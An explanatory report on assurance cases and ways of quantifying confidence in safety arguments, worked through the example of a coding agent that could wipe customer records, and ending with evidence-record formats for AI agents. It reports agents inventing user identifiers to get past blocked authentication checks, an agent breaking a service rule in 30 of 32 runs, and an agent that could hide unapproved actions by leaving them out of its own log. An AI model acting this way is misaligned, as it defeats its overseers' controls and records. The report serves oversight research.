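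These rules make it hard to forget a doubt, but they don't measure how serious it is. A trivial doubt blocks the top claim just as a grave one does, so a team with a deadline will be tempted to accept doubts instead of investigating them. Once the team accepts a doubt, the method treats the defeater as false and the claims above it as supported again. The Nimrod team did something similar when it rated the fatal fire hazard "Tolerable". A reviewer therefore needs to read the reasons for accepting each doubt at least as carefully as the evidence.

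### Does removing every listed doubt establish the claim?

Suppose the company lists three ways in which the agent could destroy customer records. Its own account might allow it ($F_1$), it might find another password ($F_2$), or it might persuade an engineer to run the command ($F_3$). Any one of these would make the system unsafe, which we can write as $U$:

$$F_1 \lor F_2 \lor F_3 \Rightarrow U.$$

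Now suppose the engineers show that all three are false. Concluding from this that the system is safe would be a mistake, which logicians call denying the antecedent. If it has rained, the street is wet, but a street can also be wet on a dry day because a pipe has burst. Similarly, the agent might write a faulty database update that an engineer approves without noticing the fault. The company's release software, which has full access to the database, then runs the update and wipes the records, even though all three items on the list are still false.

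To conclude that the system is safe, the engineers need the implication to run the other way:

$$U \Rightarrow F_1 \lor F_2 \lor F_3.$$

An argument by elimination requires a complete list of faults, which means that if the system is unsafe, at least one of the listed faults must be present. Bloomfield and colleagues make the same point by saying that the negative form of an argument is valid if its "if" can be strengthened to "if and only if".

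A positive argument also needs a complete list of faults. Its main step would be that if none of the three faults is present, the system is safe. This is the contrapositive of the second formula, so it is true in exactly the same circumstances.

Engineers can write down the claim that the list is complete. In Assurance 2.0, they put it in a side claim next to the list. The side claim needs its own support, and others can challenge it. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a newly installed electric light. The positive case is that the bulb, switch and wiring are all sound, and the side claim is that nothing else matters. A defeater challenges the side claim on the grounds that each part could be fine today and fail soon. When the engineers follow up that doubt, they find that "the light works" was too vague, and they specify how long it must keep working.

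The Software Engineering Institute's keypad example treats possible incompleteness as an undercutting defeater: "not all design errors relevant to keypad use have been identified". Goodenough writes in his 2015 slides, *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, that an eliminative argument "identifies all sources of doubt". Given what he and his colleagues wrote in 2012, this can only be an aim.

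How complete the list of possibilities can be depends on the subject. A program with four blocks has four places to look, and von Frisch could cover the range from white to black with 30 cards. A coding agent can write and run new programs, so there is no comparable method for counting the ways it might do harm.

### Should the main argument be positive or negative?

Bloomfield and colleagues prefer a positive case, with defeaters used to challenge it. They want the finished case to explain why the system is safe, with every doubt either refuted or openly accepted before outside evaluators read it. They quote a colleague, Shankar, who calls an assurance argument "a brief, not a debate". A positive case also keeps most of the reasoning free of negations, which make it easy to deny the antecedent by accident.

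They recommend that developers deliberately raise doubts to guard against confirmation bias, and they concede that some people find arguments by elimination more persuasive. Anyone who wants a fully negative argument can build one in Assurance 2.0 by putting an exact defeater near the top of the tree.

Advocates of elimination answer that a positive case can hide why it was built the way it was. A reader sees a test result under a claim, but not which doubt prompted the test or which doubts nobody followed up. If the doubts are part of the argument, a reviewer can see where it is weak and add other doubts. Goodenough and colleagues respond to the complaint that the list of doubts never ends by saying that every safety case is open to revision when new information turns up, and that their method only makes this easier to see. This is a fair answer to the charge that elimination is worse off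 than a positive case, but it doesn't make the list any more complete.

The software company BlackBerry QNX used both approaches on the same operating system. It wrote assurance cases in other notations for several years up to 2016, then switched to elimination for its 2018 certification. Its engineers argue that the new method makes the case "more honest" because it lets people doubt the structure of an argument as well as the evidence. That is the company's opinion of its own work. The earlier cases had also satisfied the auditors, so certification can't show which kind of case was better at exposing faults.

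## Can eliminated doubts be turned into a number?

Whoever approves a release may want to know whether the top claim is 80% or 99% likely to be true, in addition to seeing a list of doubts and what the engineers did about each one. If confidence rises as engineers remove doubts, an obvious number to report is how many they have removed.

### Counting the doubts

Goodenough and colleagues proposed this count. They write it i|n ("i out of n"), where n is the number of doubts at the ends of the argument's branches and i is the number that the engineers have removed. They call it Baconian probability, but it is not a probability in the usual sense. A score of 3|4 does not mean the claim has a 75% chance of being true, and 4|8 is not the same as 1|2. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the measure doesn't define how much confidence each removed doubt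 adds.

The notation comes from Cohen, who meant something different by it. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016), a NASA report, returns to Cohen's definition. In his ordered series, each test includes the ones before it, and i is the hardest test passed. Passing the fourth test therefore always gives more support than passing only the third, but nobody can say how much more. The scores are ranks, so adding or averaging them makes no sense. Cohen also refused to compare ranks between fields, because the variables differ in importance. For example, he thought that whether a bird is mating probably matters more to its plumage than the temperature does.

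Goodenough and colleagues dropped the ordering, so every doubt counts the same. Graydon illustrates the problem using two doubts about a test report. The engineers may have tested the wrong version of the software, or a random memory error may have corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. Ruling out either doubt gives a score of 1|2, but a team that has ruled out only the memory error has learned almost nothing.

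Goodenough and colleagues knew that doubts differ in importance, but said developers wouldn't pad their lists with trivial ones. Even honest engineers, though, can divide the same doubt differently. In an example from the group's 2012 report, one gap in test coverage gives a score of 1|2 or 3|4, depending on whether the analyst counts paths through the program or blocks of code.

The company with the coding agent would have the same problem. Suppose it adds the faulty database update to its earlier list of three ways the agent might destroy customer records. It has removed the first three doubts, so its score is 3|4. That score can change even if the agent and the evidence stay the same. If an engineer splits the doubt about the agent's account into five, one for each kind of command that can destroy records, the score rises to 7|8. If another engineer instead splits only the open doubt,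 into five kinds of faulty update, the score falls to 3|8.

Goodenough and colleagues advise looking at the number of doubts remaining instead of the fraction removed. This solves the problem with the first split, which still leaves one doubt open, but not with the second, which turns one open doubt into five.

Now suppose the company deals with faulty updates and reaches 4|4. A new engineer then notices that a nightly job deletes old accounts and that the agent can edit the job's settings. The score drops to 4|5, although the system has not changed. The company can reasonably lose some confidence, since it has learned of another way to be wrong. But that means its confidence at 4|4 was too high, and the score did not show this. A team whose manager wants to see 4|4 also has a reason to stop looking for a fifth doubt.

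Graydon describes a proposal by Duan and colleagues to calculate uncertainty from the number of doubts removed and the number remaining. They use the two counts as the parameters of a beta distribution, a standard curve for an uncertain proportion, and measure uncertainty by the curve's width. With eight doubts removed and two remaining, the width is 0.25. If the engineers split each doubt into five, the counts become 40 and 10 and the width falls to 0.11. The measured uncertainty more than halves even though no one has run another test.

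Graydon doesn't rule out that a count could be useful, but he knew of no study showing that it helps, or that any benefit outweighs the harm done when a weaker case gets the higher score. He recommends renaming the count so that people don't confuse it with Cohen's ranks.

### Multiplying confidence up the tree

The usual alternative is to give each claim a probability and calculate upwards. If a parent claim needs all its subclaims to be true, and the subclaims are independent, its probability is the product of theirs:

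$$c_{\text{parent}} = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n.$$

With four subclaims, each at 0.95, this product rule gives 0.81. With twenty it gives 0.36.

If the subclaims may not be independent, there is a more cautious rule. Call one minus the confidence in a claim the doubt about it. The chance that at least one subclaim is false can't be greater than the sum of the separate doubts, so

$$c_{\text{parent}} \geq 1 - \left[(1-c_1) + (1-c_2) + \dots + (1-c_n)\right].$$

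This sum-of-doubts bound gives 0.80 for four subclaims at 0.95 and 0 for twenty. A bound of 0 means that these figures guarantee nothing about the parent claim, not that the claim is false. If the twenty subclaims were always all true or all false together, confidence in the parent would be 0.95. Without knowing how the subclaims depend on each other, the company can only place its confidence somewhere between 0 and 0.95.

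Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, used to recommend both rules. They withdrew that recommendation for general use in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025). Calculated confidence falls at each level of the tree, so the figure for the top claim is always very low. The rules also take almost no account of how the argument works, so two tests that back each other up lower the result just as much as two parts that must both function.

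A more detailed case therefore tends to look worse. If engineers split a claim held at 0.95 confidence into ten parts and give each part 0.95, the product rule lowers their confidence in the claim to 0.60. To keep it at 0.95, they would have to give each part about 0.995, but it is hard to see how anyone could tell 0.995 from 0.95 by judgement alone.

A low answer can be correct, though. If twenty independent things really must all go right, and each has a 5% chance of going wrong, the chance that they all go right is 36%.

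### When two results remove different concerns

The first step in the new method is to identify why an argument has several subclaims. In the most favourable case, they remove different reasons for doubting the same claim. The example in Bloomfield and Rushby is a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, such as old debugging code that should never run but might after a fault. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%.

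Bloomfield and Rushby use "concern" to mean a scenario in which the claim is false. Suppose testing removes a share $a$ of all the concerns, weighted by how likely each is, and static analysis removes a share $b$. Together they remove everything that at least one of them removes. Adding $a$ and $b$ counts the overlap twice, so

$$c_{\text{parent}} = a + b - \text{overlap}.$$

If the two methods are independent, static analysis removes the same share of the concerns that testing covers as it does of all concerns. The overlap is then $ab$, and

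$$1 - c_{\text{parent}} = 1 - a - b + ab = (1-a)(1-b).$$

So we multiply the doubts instead of the confidences. Here the doubts are 0.05 and 0.10, and their product is 0.005, which leaves 99.5% confidence in the claim. The old product rule would have given 85.5%.

The formula assumes independence, and that assumption failed when the company used one script to judge three sets of results. If static analysis removed only concerns that testing had already removed, confidence would stay at 95%, and the remaining doubt would be ten times what the formula gives. The confidence figure can be further off when the inputs are low. For two subclaims at 49% each, the formula gives 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

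To allow for this, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by their confidence in a side claim that the two methods are different enough and together sufficient. If that confidence is 90%, the result drops to about 89.5%, which is less than testing provided alone. This reduction is too large if the only worry is overlap, because even complete overlap would leave 95%. Giving 90% weight to the side claim being true and 10% to complete overlap would yield about 99%.

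The formula also leaves out how confident the assessors were before they saw any evidence. If they were already 90% sure and static analysis left them at 90%, the analysis added no information, but the formula still divides the remaining doubt by ten. Bayes' rule would give 95%, based only on the prior and the testing. To guard against this, Bloomfield and Rushby first compare how likely a result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false, which would expose an uninformative result. A slightly informative result might still pass this check and count for too much.

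Other arguments need other rules. If each subclaim covers a separate hazard, for instance, Bloomfield and Rushby take an average weighted by each hazard's share of the risk. The choice of rule can matter more than the probabilities that go into it. They compare the rules on three subclaims at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80:

| Rule | What it assumes about the subclaims | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
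| Sum of doubts | All must be true; nothing about dependence | 0.55 |
| Product of confidences | All must be true; independent | 0.61 |
| Average | Each covers a separate, equal share of the concerns | 0.85 |
| Largest value | The concerns removed by one include those removed by the others | 0.90 |
| Product of doubts | They remove concerns independently of each other | 0.997 |

An assessor who wants a high number can choose the rule that gives the highest one, so a reviewer should ask for the probabilities and for the assessor's reasons for choosing that rule.

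### Twelve techniques and their counterexamples

Engineers had proposed ways to calculate confidence since the 1990s. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each statement depends on that of other statements. Six used theories of evidence that separate disbelief from ignorance, and one used weighted averages.

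For each technique, Graydon and Holloway noted the claims made for it and the evidence given. They then repeated its worked example and changed some of the inputs to see if the answer stayed sensible. They kept the original formulas and weights where they could, to make it hard to accuse them of misusing the technique. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve techniques. Two of the others had no worked example that they could repeat, and the third's example was unsuitable for such changes.

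One of the nine was a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues. In their example, a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. The inputs include 90% confidence that both hazards are gone and 85% confidence that the engineers identified all the hazards. The network calculates 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. When Graydon and Holloway raised the 85% figure to 99.9%, the result rose to 90.0%. When they lowered it to 0.1%, meaning the engineers had almost certainly missed something, the result was still 86.4%.

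The cause was a small table of conditional probabilities, which gives the argument's premises at most a one-in-five chance of being inadequate when the list is incomplete. The resulting number barely depends on whether the list is complete, so it is no use for judging an argument by elimination. Zhao and colleagues had described the table's values as "very arbitrary".

Another technique had the same weakness as the i|n count. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an argument covering 21 hazards, with strong evidence that engineers had failed to eliminate one of them. Support for the safety claim was 0.77, compared with 0.80 when the evidence for that hazard was good. They then relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, and support fell to 0.08.

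The papers contained very little testing with people. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged short arguments on a five-point scale. Their answers typically differed from the calculated ones by 0.66 to 1.10 points, about as much as a student's answers differed when judging the same argument twice. That is encouraging, but the researchers had used the students' answers to set up the formulas they were testing. In another study, 21 safety experts watched a presentation about a technique, and 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, though none of the experts had any data on whether it did.

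Graydon and Holloway concluded that there was little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results when practitioners used them. They suggested testing whether different people get similar answers from the same argument, and whether the answers remain similar when different teams write acceptable arguments for the same system. The hardest test would be checking whether systems with low calculated confidence later have more accidents. Accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential, so researchers would first need to build up a large historical record.

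Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these counterexamples don't affect their method, because they calculate confidence only after judging the argument logically sound. If the evidence suggests that one of 21 hazards is still present, the claim about that hazard is not true, and the assessment stops. For the incomplete hazard list, they multiply by confidence in completeness. The original 85% then gives 76.5% confidence in safety, and 99.9% gives 89.9%. They would reject the pessimistic version before calculating, although the multiplication would also have brought confidence close to zero.

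This is a good answer to the hazard-list example, but Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing on an example about splitting subclaims. Two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, but replacing the first with ten smaller ones at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. They call this example contrived and say that confidence in each smaller subclaim would be lower. Their own weighted formula offers a better defence. If the ten smaller subclaims share the weight of the one they replace, the average stays at 72.5%, although somebody then has to justify the weights.

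Their reply also does not refute the main finding of 2016. They show that their formulas give sensible results on examples, the kind of support Graydon and Holloway considered too weak. Checking soundness first prevents absurd results, but it relies on assessors noticing which claims are false. Assessors who wrongly accept a claim will probably also give it a high probability.

New schemes continue to appear. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) carries belief, disbelief and uncertainty through a whole argument, and illustrates the calculation with a simple example. Quantifying confidence may take less effort than practitioners fear. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimate that three existing methods would take 13, 14 and 26 hours on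 an argument with about 350 elements. These figures come from a model that assumes software fills in most of the settings and each judgement about a piece of evidence takes five minutes on average, which is a short time to decide whether a test result deserves 95% or 99% confidence.

### Language models as the expert panel

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in a safety case for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). They used the UK AI Security Institute's sketch of a case that a model can't do serious harm by hacking. They replaced human experts with language models, partly so that other people could repeat the procedure.

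They adapted the Delphi method, in which a coordinator polls experts separately, shows them a summary of the answers and asks again. Their panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated the probability of an event. Polling stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted towards the copies whose answers had changed least between rounds.

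Barrett and colleagues first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The questions dated from after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters and gave fewer extreme probabilities, though good calibration alone doesn't make estimates informative.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the hacking case. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 69% for the doubt that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and 67% for the doubt that developers have reasons not to shut a model down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme and get around its fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). With those figures, the chance that all eight doubts are unfounded is at most 27%, and it would be about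 1 in 3,700 if the doubts were independent. Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the case to remove or reduce most of the doubts.

Ten repetitions of the whole procedure gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. The team counted this consistency in the method's favour, but Graydon and Holloway had already pointed out that a technique that always reports medium confidence is also perfectly repeatable. Fifty copies of one model share the same training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people who learned about hacking in different ways.

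Barrett and colleagues then used invented probabilities instead of the panel's. They took a small fragment of an expanded version of the case, the claim that the developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This requires detecting the attack within a day, revising the safety case within five days, and shutting the model down within one more. The calculation had seven inputs, each between 0.6 and 0.9. The sum-of-doubts bound came to 0 and the product rule gave just under 0.2. To reach 95% by either rule, every input would have to be about 99.3%.

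Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example and found that their new method did no better. Each step depends on the one before, so the old product rule is the right one here. It gives 21.8% for the three steps, and that low figure is not the result of a poor formula.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that it is still unclear whether there is a practical way to reach the confidence needed where harms could be severe. They cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one positively. They still recommend assessing confidence, because working through the numbers can improve a safety case even when the final figure isn't credible.

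One such improvement is deciding which doubt to investigate first. In their example, refuting the doubt that new attacks go unnoticed for weeks would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 0.17 to 0.25. Refuting the doubt that managers would ignore the shutdown procedure under pressure would raise it only to 0.20. The first doubt also seemed more likely to be true and easier to investigate, so they would investigate it first. Input errors that would make the overall figure badly wrong can leave a ranking like this unchanged.

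A rough confidence figure can also show how much of the risk comes from the safety case being wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

$$R = P_{\text{ok}}\,R_{\text{ok}} + (1-P_{\text{ok}})\,R_{\text{not ok}},$$

where $P_{\text{ok}}$ is confidence in the argument, $R_{\text{ok}}$ is the risk if the argument is right, and $R_{\text{not ok}}$ is the risk if it isn't. In the earlier example of a million clean tests without a live password, these two risks were 0.03 and 5 destructive changes in six months. With 95% confidence in the argument, the result is

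$$0.95 \times 0.03 + 0.05 \times 5 \approx 0.28.$$

This is about nine times the figure in the safety case, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. At 99% confidence it would be 0.08, still mostly from the second term.

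## What should a record of evidence limits contain for an AI agent?

A reviewer can't tell from a figure such as 95% confidence what the evidence leaves out. In the coding-agent example, the reviewer also needs to know, for instance, that no test task included a live password. A claim limit is a written statement of what a piece of evidence does not establish. In 2026, researchers proposed several formats for recording claim limits for AI agents. They mostly tested whether someone can fill in a format or whether software can check it, not whether it improves anyone's judgement.

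### Writing the limit next to the evidence

The simplest format is a table with a row for each kind of evidence. Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, drew one up for messages between agents of different organisations, such as a consultant's agent ordering a scan from a laboratory's agent. Four of its seven rows, in plainer words, are:

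| Evidence | Supports | Does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's signature | Who wrote the message | That anyone logged, delivered or received it |
| Log entry | That the log contains the message | That the other side received it or handled it correctly |
| Receiver's signed receipt | That the receiver acknowledged the message | That anyone acted on it |
| Chain of permissions | That the sender had authority to act for someone else | That anyone finished the work |

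Their software accepts records that pass every check in the reviewer's chosen policy. The records support a claim only if the policy includes every check that the claim needs. If the policy doesn't require a signed receipt, the software can accept records that don't support the claim that the laboratory received the order. Similarly, "3,000 tasks passed" doesn't support the claim that the coding agent leaked no passwords, because the script never checked for leaks.

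In a test on invented healthcare messages, the software rejected all 17 faulty or incomplete sets of records. The test did not measure whether the table helps people who read it.

A table like this leaves out what the evidence depends on. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, proposes six fields for each claim about a piece of evidence. For a command that an engineer approved during the company's pilot, the fields might read:

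- **Event:** an engineer approved the command.
- **Property:** the log contains a genuine record of the approval.
- **Mechanism:** the engineer's digital signature on the log entry.
- **Assumptions:** nobody else had the engineer's signing key, and the logging software was running.
- **Limitation:** the entry does not show that the engineer understood the command.
- **Threat scope:** someone might later deny or alter the approval.

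The threat scope field is useful because a control can work well against one threat and do nothing about another. For example, a signature makes an approval hard to forge, but it doesn't stop a tired engineer from approving everything.

Brömme also suggests measuring a log's completeness by dividing the number of expected events it contains by the number it should contain. The second number has to come from outside the log. If the company's task tracker lists 400 pilot tasks and the log covers 380 of them, coverage is 95%. Counting only the tasks in the log would give 100% however many were missing. The model is conceptual, and Brömme offers no experiment with it.

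### Who wrote the evidence?

A log may also be incomplete because the people or software under review wrote it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent unless it specifies the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a rule, fixed in advance, for reaching a verdict. Zhao's worksheet has a field for each of these, and another called "out of reach" for what would stay unknown even with every record available.

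The worked example is a firm's statement that a person approves every external email. The worksheet narrows this to the claim that in March, before the agent sent any external email with an attachment, a person approved the recipient and the attachment. The possible verdicts are supported, contradicted and undecidable. One email to a press address has no matching approval in the authorisation server's log, and if that log is complete, this email is enough to contradict the claim. The server's log for another email is lost, so the verdict for that email is undecidable, because a lost record does not prove a violation. The evidence cannot show what the approver understood.

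Zhao proves that records written only by the party under review can never support a claim that it did not do something. If an agent sent one unapproved email and left it out of its log, the log would look the same as if the email had never been sent. Digital signatures don't help, because they protect only the entries that exist. Zhao cites an experiment in which a tamper check on an agent's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software caught all 28.

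For the coding agent, the company should therefore compare the agent's command log with the database's own log. The proof is sound given its assumptions, including that the independent log is accurate. The worksheet is untested, as Zhao acknowledges, and the email case is invented.

### A card for each doubt

*Defeater Cards* are records of doubts instead of records of evidence. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers on safety cases and related kinds of documentation and drew sixteen criteria from them:

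| Theme | What the card should record |
|---|---|
| Origin | How someone found the doubt; what prompted it; which version and stage of the system it concerns |
| People | The contributors' expertise; a history of their contributions and challenges |
| Reasons and scope | Why someone raised or dismissed the doubt; its premises; its severity and likelihood; the conditions where it applies; the part of the system it affects |
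| Response | The fix and its limits; monitoring and triggers for looking again; the risk that remains; how reliable the fix is |
| Debate | Challenges and replies; the doubt's status through successive reviews |

The card arranges these under what, why, who, when, where and how. One of the two worked examples is about a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight. The safety case claims that the drone reliably detects nearby aircraft, on the assumption that combining radar, a camera and radio signals makes detection more reliable. The doubt is that when the sensors disagree, the drone may switch back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. According to the card, this happened in 15 of 100 test missions.

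The proposed fix stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun. The card records that some drones can't use this fix and that a risk of missing other aircraft remains. But the card also lists radar clutter as a cause of the disagreement, which this fix doesn't address. A reviewer can notice this gap because the cause and the fix are on the same page.

Gohar and colleagues found that several published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", and the card's fields make it harder to be so vague. They also warn of "defeater hacking", where a team leaves out or misclassifies doubts to make its case look stronger. For example, the company could fill in thirty cards about trivial doubts and none about the live password. Gohar and colleagues published twelve cards covering seven systems, in addition to the two worked examples. These cards show that people who know the format can fill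 it in, but the researchers left studies with other users for later.

### Can the stored evidence settle the claim?

The formats so far depend on someone noticing a limit and writing it down. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, instead work out whether stored evidence is enough to settle a claim. Let $S(r)$ be what the stored evidence preserves of a run $r$, and let $c(r)$ be the truth about the claim in that run. The evidence is sufficient for the claim if, for every two possible runs $r$ and $r'$,

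$$S(r) = S(r') \quad\text{implies}\quad c(r) = c(r').$$

In other words, two runs that leave the same evidence must agree on whether the claim is true, or on its value if the claim is a number. Zhu and Chang applied this to a simulated hotel market in which AI agents make deals. A buyer's gain from a deal is

$$\text{gain} = \text{value to the buyer} - \text{price} - \text{value of the best alternative}.$$

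A transcript may show the price but not the buyer's private values. Two deals with identical transcripts can therefore have different gains, so a transcript alone is not enough evidence for the reported gain.

One study tested five kinds of stored evidence on 12 claims. Eight were about single deals, such as the seller's profit, and four were about whole experiments, such as whether two groups of runs differed only in the feature under study.

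| Stored evidence | Claims it settles | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores | 0 of 12 | The inputs behind the scores |
| Transcript and outcome | 0 of 12 | Private values, the rule for choosing offers, the full list of runs |
| Ordinary signed receipt | 0 of 12 | The details that each claim depends on |
| Full record of a deal, including private data | 6 of 12 | Whether the planned treatment took place, and the design of the experiment |
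| ClaimReceipt | 12 of 12 | Nothing, for these claims |

The last row is unsurprising, since Zhu and Chang designed the format to hold everything these 12 claims need. The zeros are more informative, but they also depend on which claims were chosen. For example, a transcript would be good evidence for a claim about what the agent wrote.

The company's claim is about what happened to its files. Suppose the transcript shows the agent running a clean-up program that reports success. The program would have deleted any folder from another project that was in its path, but the transcript would be the same whether or not such a folder was there. The company therefore needs a snapshot of the machine before and after each task.

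If the company had saved snapshots for the 3,000 test tasks and later discovered that its script couldn't read the database, it could repair the script and recheck the snapshots. With only transcripts and a count of passes, it would have to repeat every task. Zhu and Chang's records used 9.9 kilobytes per deal and added 0.021% to the time the model took, but snapshots of whole machines would need far more storage.

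Good records of individual runs don't show whether other runs are missing. In a separate test, Zhu and Chang signed a list of 30 planned runs before starting. When they withheld one final record, the software reported that it could not confirm that the records covered every planned run. If a company published such a list, ran ten of the listed tests and submitted only the three passes, the gap would be visible. The company could still run tests that it never listed.

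All of this comes from one simulated market. Zhu and Chang also asked a language model to predict the software's verdicts from their specification, and it got 3 of 11 right. This is weak evidence, because they tried only one model and changed the procedure after a first attempt failed, but it is a reason to doubt that other readers would interpret the format as its designers do. They did not measure whether receipts help people judge claims.

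### Does the evidence belong to this deployment?

Evidence may be complete and accurate but come from a different system than the one being assessed. Huang's study of telephone customer-service runs includes a ledger that matches each requirement to its evidence. Each entry names a deployment, a requirement, the situations in which the requirement applies, and a standard of proof. A deployment consists of the model, prompt, procedures, tools, permissions and environment, and changing any of these creates a new deployment.

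There are three possible standards of proof:

- **Exact:** the requirement holds on every run, under stated assumptions.
- **Suite:** the requirement applied at least $k$ times in a named set of tests, with no violations.
- **Risk:** the probability of a violation is at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$, for a named distribution of tasks.

A requirement is established if the evidence meets its standard. It is addressed but not established if a method in use could check it but the evidence falls short, and unaddressed if no method in use could check it. Each piece of evidence has its own record, which includes its assumptions and origin.

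In 30 of the 32 runs in Huang's data where the rule against restoring a line after the contract ends applied, the agent read that the contract had ended and restored the line anyway. A barrier that refuses the restore command would ensure that the deployment with the barrier never breaks this rule, provided that every such command goes through it. The original deployment would still fail, and there is no evidence on whether the agent follows the other rules with the barrier in place, because nobody has run it to see what it does after a refusal.

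The coding-agent company is in a similar position. It tested the agent with the old account, then gave it a new one that can read and add customer records but not alter or delete them. Suppose also that the final snapshots are missing for 60 of the 3,000 test tasks, and that the repaired script finds no destructive change in the other 2,940. Part of the company's ledger would be:

| Requirement | Account | Standard | Status | Reason |
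|---|---|---|---|---|
| No destructive change | Old | Suite: the 2,940 tasks with snapshots | Established | The script found none |
| No destructive change | New | Suite: the same tasks | Addressed, not established | Nobody has run them with this account |
| No more than 1 destructive change in 200,000 real tasks | New | Risk: 95% confidence | Addressed, not established | Too few tasks, and they are not a sample of real ones |
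| The account never alters or deletes customer records | New | Exact | Established | The database refuses such requests |
| No approved update wipes records | New | Any | Unaddressed | No test covers what happens after an engineer approves an update |

The company should repeat the tests with the new account instead of relying on the old results. An account with fewer permissions is not necessarily safer, because agents can respond to a barrier by trying something new. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a safety system blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the system blocked an agent's usual route, the agent often invented user identifiers to get past the authentication checks.

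Huang also allows for repeated tasks. One rule had no violations in 456 runs, which would put the violation rate below 0.66% at the 95% level if the runs were independent. But they were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and counting tasks instead gives a bound of

$$1 - 0.05^{1/114} \approx 2.6\%.$$

Huang's study shows that the bookkeeping works on real runs. It used simple substitutes for some of the checking methods, and it did not examine whether a ledger helps people make better decisions.

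### Grading the certainty of a claim

The company needs to decide how much weight to give that one study of blocked agents. Dantas and colleagues answer such questions with GRADE, a scale that medical researchers use to rate how certain a body of evidence is. Its four grades are High, Moderate, Low and Very Low. A claim graded High is probably close to the truth, while one graded Very Low is likely to be substantially wrong.

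Dantas and colleagues start each claim at High and lower it by one level for each of four problems:

- **Study limitations:** the researchers released no code, tested only one family of models, or didn't report how much results varied between runs.
- **Inconsistency:** independent studies disagree.
- **Indirectness:** the tasks were simulated or narrow, and differ materially from real use.
- **Imprecision:** there is only one study, it has too few tasks, or it gives no confidence interval.

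They graded nine claims from their review of 38 studies:

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | Moderate |
| Models write formal safety rules with correct syntax over 90% of the time | Moderate |
| Models translate tasks into a formal planning language with the right meaning 24.8% to 34.2% of the time | Very Low |
| Rules enforced while an agent runs achieve full compliance in closed domains | Very Low |
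| Checking a workflow diagram finds structural faults in under a second | Very Low |
| A monitor can warn up to 15.84 seconds before a violation without false alarms | Very Low |
| Blocking unsafe actions reduces the share of tasks completed safely and correctly | Very Low |
| Models improve their plans by about 20% by criticising them | Very Low |
| A method using the programming language Dafny succeeds in 86% of proofs | Very Low |

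All seven claims at the bottom share three problems: study limitations, indirectness and imprecision. The study of blocked agents is therefore a good reason to repeat the company's tests, but it doesn't reliably show how often the company's own agent would look for a way around a barrier.

The grades depend heavily on the starting level. GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low, but Dantas and colleagues started at High because a benchmark with fixed tasks and automatic scoring is more controlled than most such studies. They advise readers who prefer the stricter start to lower every grade by one level. But Low is two levels below High, so starting there would make all nine claims Very Low. A missing confidence interval can also count twice, under study limitations and again under imprecision. They did not score publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published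 more often.

On this scale, the claim that the coding agent makes a destructive change in fewer than 1 in 1,000 real tasks would also be Very Low, because the company tested one model, the tasks had no live passwords, and there was only one such study. Another million tasks of the same kind would keep improving the statistical bound but would not raise the grade, which is an advantage of the scale. But it is odd to mark the company down for testing only one model when that is the model it plans to use. Dantas and colleagues have shown that people can apply the scale to research on agents, but not that the grades make readers' confidence more accurate.

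### A completed record

A format can have all the right fields and still allow useless records. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes ten questions that a record of a decision should answer, including what the decision does not establish, what must stay true for it to hold, and how someone can challenge it. Brandes tested the format's existing automatic check on 164 faulty versions of three invented records. It rejected all 51 that lacked a required section and none of the other 113. It also accepted a record with an empty claim, an empty rule and no stated limits. Stricter checks can catch empty fields and contradictions, but no check of the record alone can distinguish a true record from a false one of the same form.

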